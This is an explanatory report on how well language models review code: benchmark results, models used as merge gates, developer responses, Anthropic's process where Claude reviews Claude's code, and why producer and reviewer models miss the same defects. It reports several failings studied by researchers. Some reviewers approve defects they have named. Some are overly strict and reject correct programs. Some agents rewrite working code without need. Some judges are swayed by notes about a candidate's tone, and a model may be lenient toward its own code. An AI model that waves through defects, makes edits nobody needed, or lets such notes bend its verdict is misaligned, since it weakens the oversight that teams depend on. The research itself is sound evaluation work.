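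It is hard to say whether a more thorough reviewer also produces more noise, because results differed between the first and second versions of the benchmark. In the first, which Pereira, Sinha and colleagues described in *CR-Bench* (2026), asking models to find what they had missed increased the noise. In the second, the same kind of instruction raised both detection and average usefulness for all four models.

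### When the answer key is a human review

Other benchmarks start from human reviewers' comments. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, March 2026) introduces c-CRAB, which turns these comments into executable tests. A model writes each test so that it fails on the original code and passes once the problem is fixed. To score a model reviewer, the researchers give its comments to a coding agent, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, which revises the code without seeing the test. The reviewer gets credit if the revised code passes.

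From 1,313 human comments, the researchers obtained 234 usable tests. Claude Code's reviews passed 32.1% of them, Devin's 24.8%, PR-Agent's 23.1% and Codex's 20.1%. At least one of the four tools passed in 41.5% of cases. The human reviewers score 100% only because the researchers kept just the comments that had led the coding agent to a passing fix.

A review can fail a test even when it finds the problem. In one pull request, a database field could hold only 200 characters. The human reviewer wanted a field type without that limit. Claude Code noticed the limit too, but suggested raising it to 400. The review failed because the test checked for the new field type. Tests like this, which inspect the text of the code instead of running it, make up 82% of the benchmark. On the 42 tests that do run the code, three of the four tools, including Codex, each passed 38.1%, and Codex wrote only a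 quarter as many comments as Claude Code.

Human reviewers commented more on design, documentation and maintainability, while the tools commented more on unusual inputs and missing tests. Two researchers read 92 of the tools' comments and judged 84% of them useful. Claude Code's score of 32% therefore means that it often missed what a particular reviewer had raised, not that two thirds of its comments were wrong.

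*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) compares model reviews more directly with human comments. Kumar collected 350 pull requests and tested eight models, now old, on 100 of them. Given only the changes and a short summary, the models raised between 21% (GPT-4o mini) and 31% (DeepSeek V3) of the issues that people had raised. Kumar gives no human baseline, and two people reviewing the same change would not raise all the same issues either.

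All eight models scored highest when they saw the least context, and adding related code or test outlines lowered their scores. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that agents need knowledge of the wider project, because the agents in CRBugBench chose which files to open, whereas Kumar's prompts contained at most about 2,500 tokens (word fragments), selected in advance by a program. Kumar's result is a good reason to avoid pasting extra code into prompts automatically, but it does not justify denying agents access to the repository.

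Kumar also counted comments that described nonexistent code or made false claims about the real code. Averaged over the three amounts of context, these made up 19% of GPT-4o's comments, 23% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 42% of Llama 3.3 70B's. The share was 32% for DeepSeek V3, which raised more of the human reviewers' concerns than any other model.

### Reviewing the instructions for coding agents

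The lowest scores come from the instruction files, such as AGENTS.md, that developers write for coding agents. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, November 2026) found that about 72% of 2,870 pull requests that changed such files received no substantive review of the instructions.

They then gave 446 of the pull requests to three agents and counted how many of 1,912 concerns raised by humans each agent also raised. OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 Pro raised 3.9%, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 raised 3.2%, and Codex with GPT-5.5 raised 1.3%. Together, the three agents raised 6.9%.

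In the original reviews, people most often commented that something was missing, such as a command or a prerequisite. This made up 25% of the concerns in human comments and 5% of those in model comments. Formatting and spelling made up 3% of human concerns and 19% of model concerns. In the test, the agents raised only one of the 146 human concerns that a rule was pointless. Such a rule has no bug for an agent to find, though a person who knows the project can tell that it adds nothing.

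These results are a weak measure of what the models could do. The agents used their products' standard review commands, which are made mainly for code, and a third of Codex's reviews were brief dismissals. An agent that loads the file under review as its own instructions may also be less likely to flag problems in it. Yang, He and Zhou gave the models no credit for valid concerns that people hadn't raised, and at least one of their examples of a model error is doubtful. Codex and Claude Code both gave Java 25, not Java 21, as the latest version with long-term support. Yang, He and Zhou call this an invention, but Java 25 became a long-term support version in September 2025, so the models had probably applied newer knowledge to an older file.

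### False alarms and undiscovered bugs

A detection rate on known bugs doesn't measure false alarms. Opus 5 reported about six findings per pull request in CRBugBench, and usually at most one or two of them could have identified the known bug. Nobody checked whether the others were real problems. Every pull request contained a bug, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would report problems in bug-free code.

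Nor can these benchmarks simply count every unmatched finding as a mistake, because their answer keys are incomplete. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues examined a set of 50 pull requests with 136 known issues and found 41 other concerns that at least three tools had raised independently. Ten tools, for example, had reported the same off-by-one error. Many of the concerns they inspected were real bugs, though they caution that tools with similar training may also make the same false report. In the other direction, none of 20 tools had raised six of the listed issues, four of which were minor matters of style, and at least three more were wrong or debatable. (Most of these researchers work for the company that runs the benchmark, and two work for companies whose review tools it ranks.)

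No answer key includes bugs that nobody has noticed. Opus 5 found 80% of the bugs that reviewers caught and 64% of those discovered later, so it might do even worse on unnoticed bugs. But it might also find some of them by checking things that people never check.

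## How far can a model's verdict on code be trusted?

A reviewer that lists possible bugs can mention anything suspicious, and it gets credit if one finding is right. To give a verdict, it must also decide whether any finding should block the change. Suppose a reviewer comments that the account deletion function "may not reflect recent activity" and then approves the pull request. The review would count as a success on a benchmark of known bugs because the comment identifies the defect. But the approval is a false acceptance, and the company deletes the wrong accounts.

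A reviewer that gives verdicts must avoid both approving faulty code and rejecting correct code. Both mistakes matter when a team requires a model's approval before a change can go ahead.

### Wrong patches that pass the tests

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three Claude models as gates in November 2026, using 90 patches that coding agents had written to resolve reported issues in Django. (Shen develops a tool that uses such a gate.) All 90 patches passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, but 60 failed stronger tests from a project called SWE-ABS. The researchers later checked all 90 labels against written rules and changed 11, leaving 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones.

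The models received the text of the issue and the project with the patch applied. They could read files, run code and write their own tests, but they couldn't see the tests used to label the patches or use the internet. They were instructed to reject a patch only if it failed to meet a requirement or had a functional defect that mattered. Each model reviewed each patch at three effort settings, which control how much work the model does before it answers.

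| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Wrong patches rejected for the tested defect | Mean cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 67% | 6% | 22% | $0.044 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 47% | 6% | 38% | $0.095 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 45% | 6% | 40% | $0.120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, low | 65% | 6% | 24% | $0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, medium | 60% | 9% | 33% | $0.027 |
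| Claude Sonnet 5.5, high | 49% | 9% | 40% | $0.047 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, low | 78% | 6% | 16% | $0.002 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, medium | 64% | 20% | 22% | $0.004 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, high | 51% | 11% | 31% | $0.008 |

*Based on 55 wrong and 35 correct patches, from Shen and colleagues.*

All three models accepted fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low effort, but even at high effort they accepted about half of the wrong patches. Opus improved mostly between low and medium effort, where each additional wrong patch it caught cost $0.41 in extra reviewing, compared with $2.30 between medium and high. Sonnet and Haiku benefited more from going from medium to high. Haiku at high effort came close to Opus at medium for 8% of the cost, though the sample is too small to tell whether the two are equally good.

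At low effort, Opus skipped its private reasoning in 18 reviews and approved the patch every time. Twelve of those patches were correct, so part of its low false alarm rate comes from approving patches it barely examined.

### Noticing a defect and approving it anyway

Across all nine settings, 146 of the 205 rejections of wrong patches named the defect that made the patch wrong. But so did the comments in 111 of the 290 approvals of wrong patches. At high effort, Opus named the defect in 36 of its 55 reviews of wrong patches and still approved 14 of those 36 patches. Its detection rate would be 65% if it only had to list the defect, while its verdicts stopped 55% of the wrong patches, some of them for other reasons. (Claude models did this classification and no person checked it, so the counts are approximate.)

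The model may have found the defect and underestimated it, or it may have been right to approve the code because the issue never specified the behaviour that the stronger test checks. The SWE-ABS tests derive from the official fix, so they can require behaviour specific to that fix. In the account deletion example, such a test might require a particular result for accounts with no recorded activity, which the requirement doesn't mention.

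The study's main weakness is that many of the patches it counted as wrong failed tests for behaviour that the issue may not have required. Claude Opus 5.5 judged that the issue required the tested behaviour for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches, did not require it for 32, and was unclear for 14. The other 3 had no failing test, because the researchers found their defects by reading the code. Opus accepted 25 of the wrong patches at high effort, and 17 of those were among the 32. Without those 32 patches, Opus accepted 8 of 23 (35%), Sonnet 9 (39%) and Haiku 11 (48%), and the benefit of high effort over low was no longer statistically significant.

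The 35% isn't a reliable correction either, because the model that made these judgments was also one of the reviewers under test and knew the study's overall results. The error rates also depend on the relabelling. With the original labels, Opus at high effort accepted 55% of the wrong patches and rejected 17% of the correct ones. The researchers changed the labels after seeing the verdicts, but they rechecked every patch, which avoids the bias of rechecking only the disputed ones.

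The results may also differ on private code. Given only the text of the issues, Opus could write about two thirds of the lines in the official fixes, not counting lines already in the issues, so it had probably seen many of the fixes in training. This didn't seem to help it judge patches. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches where it could reproduce the whole fix and 31% where it could reproduce only part. It may have approved patches because they resembled the fix it remembered, although the wrong patches in the first group may also have been harder to judge.

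### What does a gate achieve?

How much a gate helps depends on how many of the incoming patches are wrong. Shen and colleagues found that SWE-ABS rejects 16.7% of the agent-written Django patches that pass the usual tests. Out of 1,000 such patches, 167 would be wrong and 833 correct. At its exact high-effort rates, Opus would accept about 76 of the wrong patches and 785 of the correct ones. Correct patches would therefore make up 91.2% of those accepted, up from 83.3% of those submitted.

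In general, if w is the share of incoming patches that are wrong, a the false acceptance rate and f the false alarm rate, then

share of accepted patches that are correct = (1 − w)(1 − f) / [(1 − w)(1 − f) + wa]

The gate stops more than half of the wrong patches, but one in eleven accepted patches is still wrong. It rejects 91 wrong patches and 48 correct ones, so about a third of its rejections are mistakes. If half of the incoming patches were wrong, only 67.5% of the accepted ones would be correct. With the original labels and 16.7% wrong patches, 88% of the accepted patches would be correct instead of 91%.

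An approval from Opus at high effort multiplies the odds that a patch is wrong by a / (1 − f), or about 0.48, where a is the share of wrong patches it approves and f is its false alarm rate, the share of correct patches it rejects. A rejection multiplies the odds by (1 − a) / f, or about 9.5, so it is much stronger evidence than an approval. The 9.5 is uncertain, however, because it is based on only two false alarms. If the actual false alarm rate were 15%, a rejection would multiply the odds by less than 4.

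The three models produced 27 false alarms across all settings, and 18 of these described a real defect that the official fix also has. A developer might want to know about such a defect even if it's no reason to block the patch.

### Rejecting correct programs

Other studies found that models are too strict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave models short Python programs and asked whether each met a written requirement. Every task had a correct program and a buggy one. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, while the longest also asked the model to explain a "no" and fix the code. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1, most of which are now old.

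In November 2026, Farrag's *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* repeated the experiment with GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash, MiMo V2.6 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash. The longer prompt again increased false alarms, but the rates were far lower than in the original experiment.

| Models and labels | Correct programs rejected, verdict only | Correct programs rejected, with explanation and fix |
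|---|---|---|
| Five older models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six newer models, labels checked with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six newer models, disputed labels checked again | 3.7% | 5.9% |

*Averages from Farrag; the last two rows also include Java programs.*

Wrong labels were a large part of the problem. In one of the three collections of programs, the test code defined its checks but never ran them, so any program that loaded passed. After an audit with stronger tests, Farrag still found 79 programs that were labelled correct but failed on valid inputs. The models had often rejected these programs for good reason. The last row may be slightly too low because the search for hidden defects focused on programs that a model had rejected.

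The newer models accepted only about 1% of the buggy programs with either prompt. When they correctly rejected a program under the longer prompt, their fix passed the task's tests 93% of the time. For 100 programs of which 10 are buggy, Farrag estimates that the longer prompt adds two false alarms and produces about nine working fixes. The longer prompt is worthwhile if a developer reads the review, but an automatic gate that uses only the verdict gets the false alarms and no benefit.

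Stronger models were less affected. With the longer prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the correct programs, 1.9 percentage points more than when it was asked only for a verdict. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%, an increase of 7.8 points. Qwen 3.7 Plus was also less strict than the smaller Qwen 3.8 Flash.

Both studies asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation couldn't change the verdict. Their results therefore don't show that asking a model to reason is harmful. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test on hardware designs, asking for the reasoning before the verdict improved results more than any other change. The models' main problem was again that they were too strict. Farrag reports that the 12 models rejected 2% to 59% of the correct designs, while all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones.

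### An agent that tested its own fix

A model that can run code can still raise false alarms. Farrag also gave 300 of the Python programs to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6.2 Astra, with the longer prompt and permission to run code. Codex accepted none of the 157 buggy programs, but it rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones (18.2%).

The agent ran commands in 171 of its 183 rejections. In 168 of these, it replaced the program under review with its own fix and tested only the fix. If the fix works, that shows that the fix is a good program, but it says nothing about whether the original was faulty. The agent should have run the original on an input where it expected a wrong answer. (The 168 cases include both buggy and correct programs, so they don't show how many of the 26 false alarms came about in this way.)

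Access to tools probably didn't cause the strictness, because GPT-6 Luna, from the same company, rejected 16.8% of these correct programs without tools. Some of the 26 rejections may also have been justified, because this comparison used the labels from before the final check.

Running a test on the original program can still mislead if the model wrote the test. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), 82% of the patches that failed a test the model generated were wrong, but only 30% of those that passed were correct. One generated test covers much less than a project's full set of tests, so passing it is weak evidence that a patch is correct.

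### Changing code that already works

A false alarm does more damage when a model acts on it. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) had models look for bugs in a program and fix them, for up to 100 rounds. The programs were correct and incorrect C++ solutions to 20 competition problems. In each round, the model saw only the current code, not earlier versions or test results.

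Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, run at temperature zero, started from correct programs and made one edit at a time. It broke the program in 29% of the rounds that began with a correct one, and repaired it in 6% of the rounds that began with a faulty one. At these rates, one round on 90 correct and 10 faulty programs would break about 26 and repair fewer than one. The model would break more programs than it repaired whenever more than about 17% were already correct, since 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.29) ≈ 0.17.

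The damage rate varied a lot with the set-up, falling to 16.5% when the model rewrote the whole file instead of making one edit. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model, temperature, editing method and starting point, the model was more likely to break a correct program than to repair a faulty one. In some runs, it kept adding and removing the same change without settling on a version, sometimes switching between a correct program and a faulty one. Both models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B, are small and old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

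Newer models still make unnecessary changes, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did on Wynter's defect-free pull requests. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave five models 200 reports of bugs that developers had already fixed. In May 2026, even the best models proposed undesirable changes in 35% to 65% of cases. The researchers conclude that the instructions must present leaving the code alone as a success.

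### Approving wrong feedback

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found that models were extremely lenient when judging feedback on code. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same models then judged whether the feedback was valid. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models. The judges typically recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

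Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so such a judge would still be right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than a judge that approved everything (92.5%).

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest model, caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share of all 14. A majority vote of the 14 models didn't help, catching only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When Jain and colleagues instead rejected any feedback that at least four models objected to, they caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. All 14 models are now old, and they judged comments about code, not the code itself. Rejecting a comment requires finding the mistake in a plausible explanation, which may be harder than finding a bug in a short program.

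### Why are some reviewers lenient and others strict?

The task explains much of the difference. Both November 2026 studies ran Claude Haiku 5.5 at high effort. In Shen's, it accepted 51% of the wrong patches. In Farrag's, all six models together accepted about 30 buggy programs with the longer prompt, so Haiku accepted at most about 5% of the buggy programs it reviewed. Farrag's programs were short functions with planted defects and a clear requirement. Shen's patches were changes to Django, a large project, and had already passed one set of tests, which had filtered out the obvious mistakes. If a team already runs good tests, the errors that reach its model reviewer will mostly be like those in Shen's patches.

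A more capable model can miss less faulty code and also reject less correct code, as Opus did compared with Haiku at high effort on the Django patches. A model that is merely stricter, like Gemini 2.5 Pro in the Singapore study, misses less faulty code but rejects more correct code. Wang-Lin and colleagues caused the opposite shift in Qwen2.5-7B by suppressing a pattern of internal activity associated with judging code to be buggy. The model stopped editing, so it broke no correct programs but repaired no faulty ones.

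The prompt can also move the threshold. Shen told the models in the prompt not to reject patches over minor problems, which may have made them more lenient, but Shen didn't test other wordings. In April 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested prompts directly by having the judge pick the correct one of two pieces of code. They added a short note about each piece without changing the code.

Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open model, chose the correct program 61% of the time when it came first and 44% when it came second. When a note described the first program as confident and constructive in tone and the second as hesitant, the model chose the first almost regardless of the code. Its accuracy rose to 93% when the correct program came first and fell to 8% when it came second.

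The GPT-based judge was more accurate, but notes affected it too, sometimes in an unexpected direction. It picked the correct unit test 77% of the time without a note, but only 63% when a note attributed that test to a well-known model. The judge was choosing between two candidates, so these results don't show how often the same notes would change a gate's verdict on a single patch. But pull requests usually come with a description written by the producer, which could have a similar influence.

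Repeating the review may not expose the problem. Without a note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gave the same answer twice in 59% of cases. With the note about tone, that rose to 86%, but the model's average accuracy over both orders fell slightly, from 53% to 51%.

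## How do developers use and answer model reviews?

The effect of model reviews depends partly on how people respond to them, because a developer can overrule a wrong verdict and a real finding helps only if someone fixes the bug. Companies also cite these responses as evidence that a reviewer is accurate, but that inference is much harder to justify.

### How common is model review?

In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote (Kerner, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, 2026). CodeRabbit, which sells a model reviewer, sponsored the survey.

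Of the respondents, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, and 74% said that a person always or usually verifies what a review tool flags. But manual review can be shallow, since 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail, and another 11% mostly check that it runs and passes the tests. Only 22% said their organisations track the defects that reach production, so the rest may have no good way to tell what their reviews miss.

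The share is much lower in public projects. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2.83 million pull requests by coding agents from January 2024 to mid-April 2026. Of these, 248,641 (8.8%) received at least one AI review. In 84% of the reviewed pull requests, the product that wrote the code also reviewed it, and GitHub Copilot accounted for four fifths of those cases. The practice grew from fewer than 100 pull requests in the first quarter of 2025 to roughly 80,000 in the third.

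The 47% and 8.8% figures are compatible because the first is the share of respondents whose organisations rely on such reviews at all, and the second is a share of individual pull requests. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb also had no access to private code and could count only tools that leave a recognisable signature.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic has published more about its own use of model review than most companies. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) reports that 16% of the company's pull requests received substantive comments before it introduced its review system, and 54% did afterwards. Engineers marked less than 1% of the system's findings as incorrect. An average review took about 20 minutes, and Anthropic put the typical price at $15 to $25.

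The rise from 16% to 54% means that pull requests now get more comments, as expected after adding a reviewer that runs on nearly all of them, but it doesn't measure how many more bugs the company catches. The system reported an average of 7.5 issues in pull requests of over 1,000 lines and 0.5 in those under 50 lines. Per 100 changed lines, that is fewer than 0.75 issues in the large ones and more than 1 in the small ones. Large changes may contain fewer bugs per line, but the system may also miss more of the bugs in them, as other review tools do.

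The share of findings that engineers marked as incorrect, 1%, is hard to interpret without knowing how many findings they assessed. A false alarm goes unmarked whether an engineer reads and ignores it or never reads it. If engineers gave feedback on only 5% of the findings, they would have marked a fifth of those as incorrect.

### From reviewing to approving

In March, Anthropic's system could comment but not approve, and the decision to merge belonged to a person. By October this had changed for some of the company's own code. Claude now writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes how a typical change reaches users:

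1. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter. A second agent, which starts without the first one's conversation, reviews the change.
2. Every pull request goes through automatic checks, including tests and type checking. A failure blocks the merge.
3. Several Claude agents look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on each finding. A separate review covers security. Unresolved findings from either review also block the merge.
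4. A classifier estimates the risk and decides whether the change needs approval from two people, one person or nobody.
5. The automatic checks run again on the latest version of the main code with the change applied.
6. Anthropic's employees use the new version first, and other users get it gradually. The team can switch off a faulty feature or revert the change, which means undoing it.

Some parts of the code always require a person's approval. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's commentary, lists billing, the automatic updater and the files that control the automatic checks, and adds that an agent's approval never counts as a person's. Customers can now set similar rules in a policy file, described in Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, which can specify how many people must approve changes to each part of a repository and where Claude may approve.

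In this process, one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change, paddo writes.

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, because the share would probably have risen if the team had stopped checking its code. But the number of reverted changes may still have gone up. If the team merged 1,000 pull requests and reverted 50, then merged 2,000 and reverted 60, the share would fall by 40% while reverts rose by 20%.

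The fall can also have causes other than review. The models that write the code may have improved, or developers may have split their work into smaller changes, so that each one was less likely to fail. The team can also respond to a bug by switching off the feature or merging a fix, and neither counts as a revert. Wang doesn't compare the team with a similar one that kept its old process, so the figures can't separate these explanations. (Every reviewer in the process is also a Claude model, which matters if models are lenient towards their own code.)

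### Do developers act on the comments?

Independent studies report more mixed results. In 2023, the home appliance company Beko started using a reviewer based on GPT-4, which is now long out of date. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian et al., 2024) analysed 4,335 pull requests from three Beko projects, including 1,568 that the model had reviewed.

A new rule required developers to label how they had dealt with each comment. Of 1,408 model comments, they labelled 73.8% "resolved", meaning they had made the suggested change, and 21.3% "won't fix", meaning the comment was faulty or they couldn't implement it. The share labelled "resolved" ranged from 55% in one project to 90% in another.

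The 73.8% may well be too high. It represents about 1,040 comments, but the researchers counted only 157 commits (saved sets of changes) after reviews, 88 of them before a person had commented. One commit can address several comments, and the two counts may not cover exactly the same pull requests. But if developers had acted on all 1,040 comments, each commit would have addressed six or seven on average, which seems unlikely because the model averaged fewer than four comments per pull request. Cihan and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have marked comments "resolved" without acting on them.

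The study shows that the model didn't replace human review. People wrote 0.31 comments per pull request before the model was introduced and 0.28 afterwards, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, although it fell in one of the three projects. The study doesn't report how often developers acted on human comments.

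In open-source projects, developers seem to ignore most model comments. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) cites an earlier large-scale analysis in which developers addressed 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of comments by review agents. Different rules probably explain part of the contrast with Beko, where developers had to answer each comment, while most people on GitHub can ignore a bot without consequence. Yang and colleagues also note that developers sometimes accept unhelpful comments from people for social reasons, which gives human comments an advantage unrelated to their quality.

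Chowdhury and Ferdous studied what happened to 3,109 pull requests by coding agents. Developers merged 45.2% of the 281 that had only automated reviews and 68.4% of the 1,176 that had only human reviews. They closed 34.9% of the first group without merging, compared with 21.6% of the second.

The researchers blame the difference partly on noise. Using mainly keywords to identify important problems, they found that at most 30% of the comments raised one in 59 of the 98 closed pull requests with only automated reviews. But they didn't calculate this share for the merged pull requests, so the noise may have been just as bad there. Another explanation is that nobody on the project was interested in the change, so it received no human comments and wasn't merged. In 36 of the 98 cases, the reviewer was GitHub's security scanner, which relies largely on fixed rules, so the result isn't only about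 language models.

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb have by far the largest sample, but they didn't measure whether comments led to changes or compare the reviews with human ones. Their most useful result here is the delay before the first AI review. Where they had complete data, the median was 4.7 minutes if the same product had written the code and 1.2 minutes if another product had. A person who reviews the change later will therefore often see the model's comments before forming an opinion.

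### How do model comments affect human reviewers?

One respondent in the Beko study worried that reviewers would assume the bot had already reported every problem. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested a similar concern in a controlled experiment. They planted 48 problems, from duplicated code to logic errors, in 12 short Java and Python programs. 29 developers with professional experience wrote 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions.

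In the first condition, the developers worked without help. In the second, they started from a review by ChatGPT Plus, which ran GPT-4. In the third, they started from a review that listed exactly the planted problems. The researchers had written this review themselves but told the developers it was automatically generated. In both assisted conditions, the developers could delete, edit and add comments.

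| | No help | GPT-4 review | Perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the starting review | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Problems in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Different lines that drew comments | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time per review | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

*Means from Tufano and colleagues, except that the planted problems are medians and the lines are totals over 24 reviews.*

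Starting from a GPT-4 review made developers' final reviews longer but did not help them find more of the planted problems. GPT-4 flagged 42% of these problems on average, but the developers added few others, and their median was the same as that of developers who had no help. They concentrated on the lines GPT-4 had flagged, while developers without help commented on a wider range of lines and differed more from each other.

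The additional problems GPT-4 found were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated the severity of each problem from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, and GPT-4's other findings averaged 1.6. In one of these, GPT-4 suggested adding comments to code that was fairly easy to understand. It also missed a serious bug in a number converter, which used base 8 for hexadecimal numbers instead of base 16.

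Even the perfect review saved no time, because developers still had to read each comment and check it against the code. Developers took longer in the assisted conditions, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that model reviews slow people down.

With only 24 reviews per condition, the experiment could have missed moderate effects. The programs were also at most 528 lines long, and GPT-4 is a much weaker reviewer than current models. A better model would presumably show developers more serious bugs, as the perfect review did. Developers might still look mainly at the code the model flagged, and this could matter more if they come to trust the model. Tufano and colleagues recommend that people review the code before seeing the model's comments, but then the model would not save them time.

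### What does a developer's response measure?

In the same experiment, acceptance was only weakly related to accuracy. Developers kept 89% of the problems that GPT-4 reported and practically all of those in the perfect review, although GPT-4 had found 42% of the planted problems and the perfect review included all of them.

People can respond only to the comments a model makes, so a model can have a high acceptance rate or a high usefulness score and still detect very few of the problems.

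Acceptance isn't a reliable measure of false alarms. A developer may ignore a correct comment because the bug is rare or the deadline is close. They may also act on a wrong one because the change is harmless and arguing would take longer, especially if an unresolved comment blocks the merge. Acceptance most directly measures whether someone thought the comment was worth acting on, which is useful to know because paying for a reviewer that everyone ignores wastes money.

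Increasingly, another model acts on a review's findings. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) explains that on the Claude Code team, an agent commonly does the follow-up work after a review, so the author may return to a pull request that has already changed. Such a change shows that one model acted on another's finding, not that a developer agreed with it. Models also tend to edit correct code when asked to fix it, so a high rate of changes after review could even be a bad sign.

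According to paddo, the team turns every past incident into a test case for the reviewer and keeps a new prompt, tool or model only if the reviewer's score improves. These tests don't depend on anyone's response, and they measure detection of known failures. To estimate false alarms as well, a team would need people to check a random sample of findings, including those nobody answered.

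## Why do two models miss the same defects?

Suppose one model gets 10% of its programming tasks wrong, and a second model misses 17% of defects when it reviews code. If the reviewer catches the first model's errors as often as it catches errors in general, 1.7% of tasks will end with an approved defect (10% × 17%). More defects will get through if both models struggle with the same tasks, even though they never communicate.

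### The basic result

Let d be the difficulty of a task, w(d) the probability that the producer gets it wrong, and m(d) the probability that the reviewer misses the defect if there is one. Assume for now that on tasks of the same difficulty, the two models' mistakes have nothing to do with each other. The probability that a task ends with an approved defect is then w(d) × m(d), and the average over all tasks is

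escape rate = E[w × m] = E[w] × E[m] + Cov(w, m)

E is the average over tasks, so E[w] × E[m] is the estimate from multiplying the two average rates. The covariance, Cov(w, m), is defined as the average of w × m minus E[w] × E[m]. It is positive if the reviewer tends to miss more on tasks the producer tends to get wrong.

In this example, 90% of tasks are easy and 10% are hard:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
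|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Producer's error rate, w | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Reviewer's miss rate, m | 10% | 80% | 17% |
| Producer's errors | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Errors that the reviewer misses | 4.5 | 44 | 48.5 |

The escape rate is 4.85%, almost three times the 1.7% expected under independence, and the covariance accounts for the difference of 3.15 percentage points. The reviewer would miss 17% of defects if every task contained one, but it misses 48.5% of this producer's errors because more than half of those errors are in the tasks it reviews worst. A benchmark that plants one defect in each of a broad sample of tasks would therefore measure a miss rate of about 17%, while a team that uses the reviewer on this producer's code would see 48.5%.

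Running tests first can widen the gap. If the tests catch 80% of the errors on easy tasks but only 20% on hard ones, 53 of the 100 errors reach the reviewer, and it misses about 36 of them, or 68%. Fewer defects escape overall, but the reviewer looks much worse. This may partly explain why the Claude models in Shen's Django experiment, which saw only patches that had passed a set of tests, accepted so many wrong ones.

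Even if the same model reviewed each task twice and the two reviews were independent, the second would still miss about 74% of the defects that the first missed, because more than 90% of those defects are in hard tasks.

### Where the model comes from

Engineers worked this out long before language models, for a technique called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program without talking to each other, a computer runs all the versions on each input, and the majority answer is used. The technique's appeal depends heavily on the versions failing independently. Two versions that each fail once in 1,000 runs would fail together only once in a million if their failures were unrelated.

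Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that even perfectly separate teams shouldn't expect this. They gave each input a difficulty, θ, which is the share of a population of programmers whose programs would fail on it. If two programs come from separate random draws from that population, the probability that both fail on a random input is

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

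The variance in difficulty across inputs is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. In practice, inputs differ in difficulty, so the programs will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. If one program fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too.

Reliable programs can fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example with five inputs, one of which makes up 99% of use and causes no failures. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If two programs failed independently, they would fail together about 0.003% of the time, but in the example they do so 0.37% of the time, over 100 times as often.

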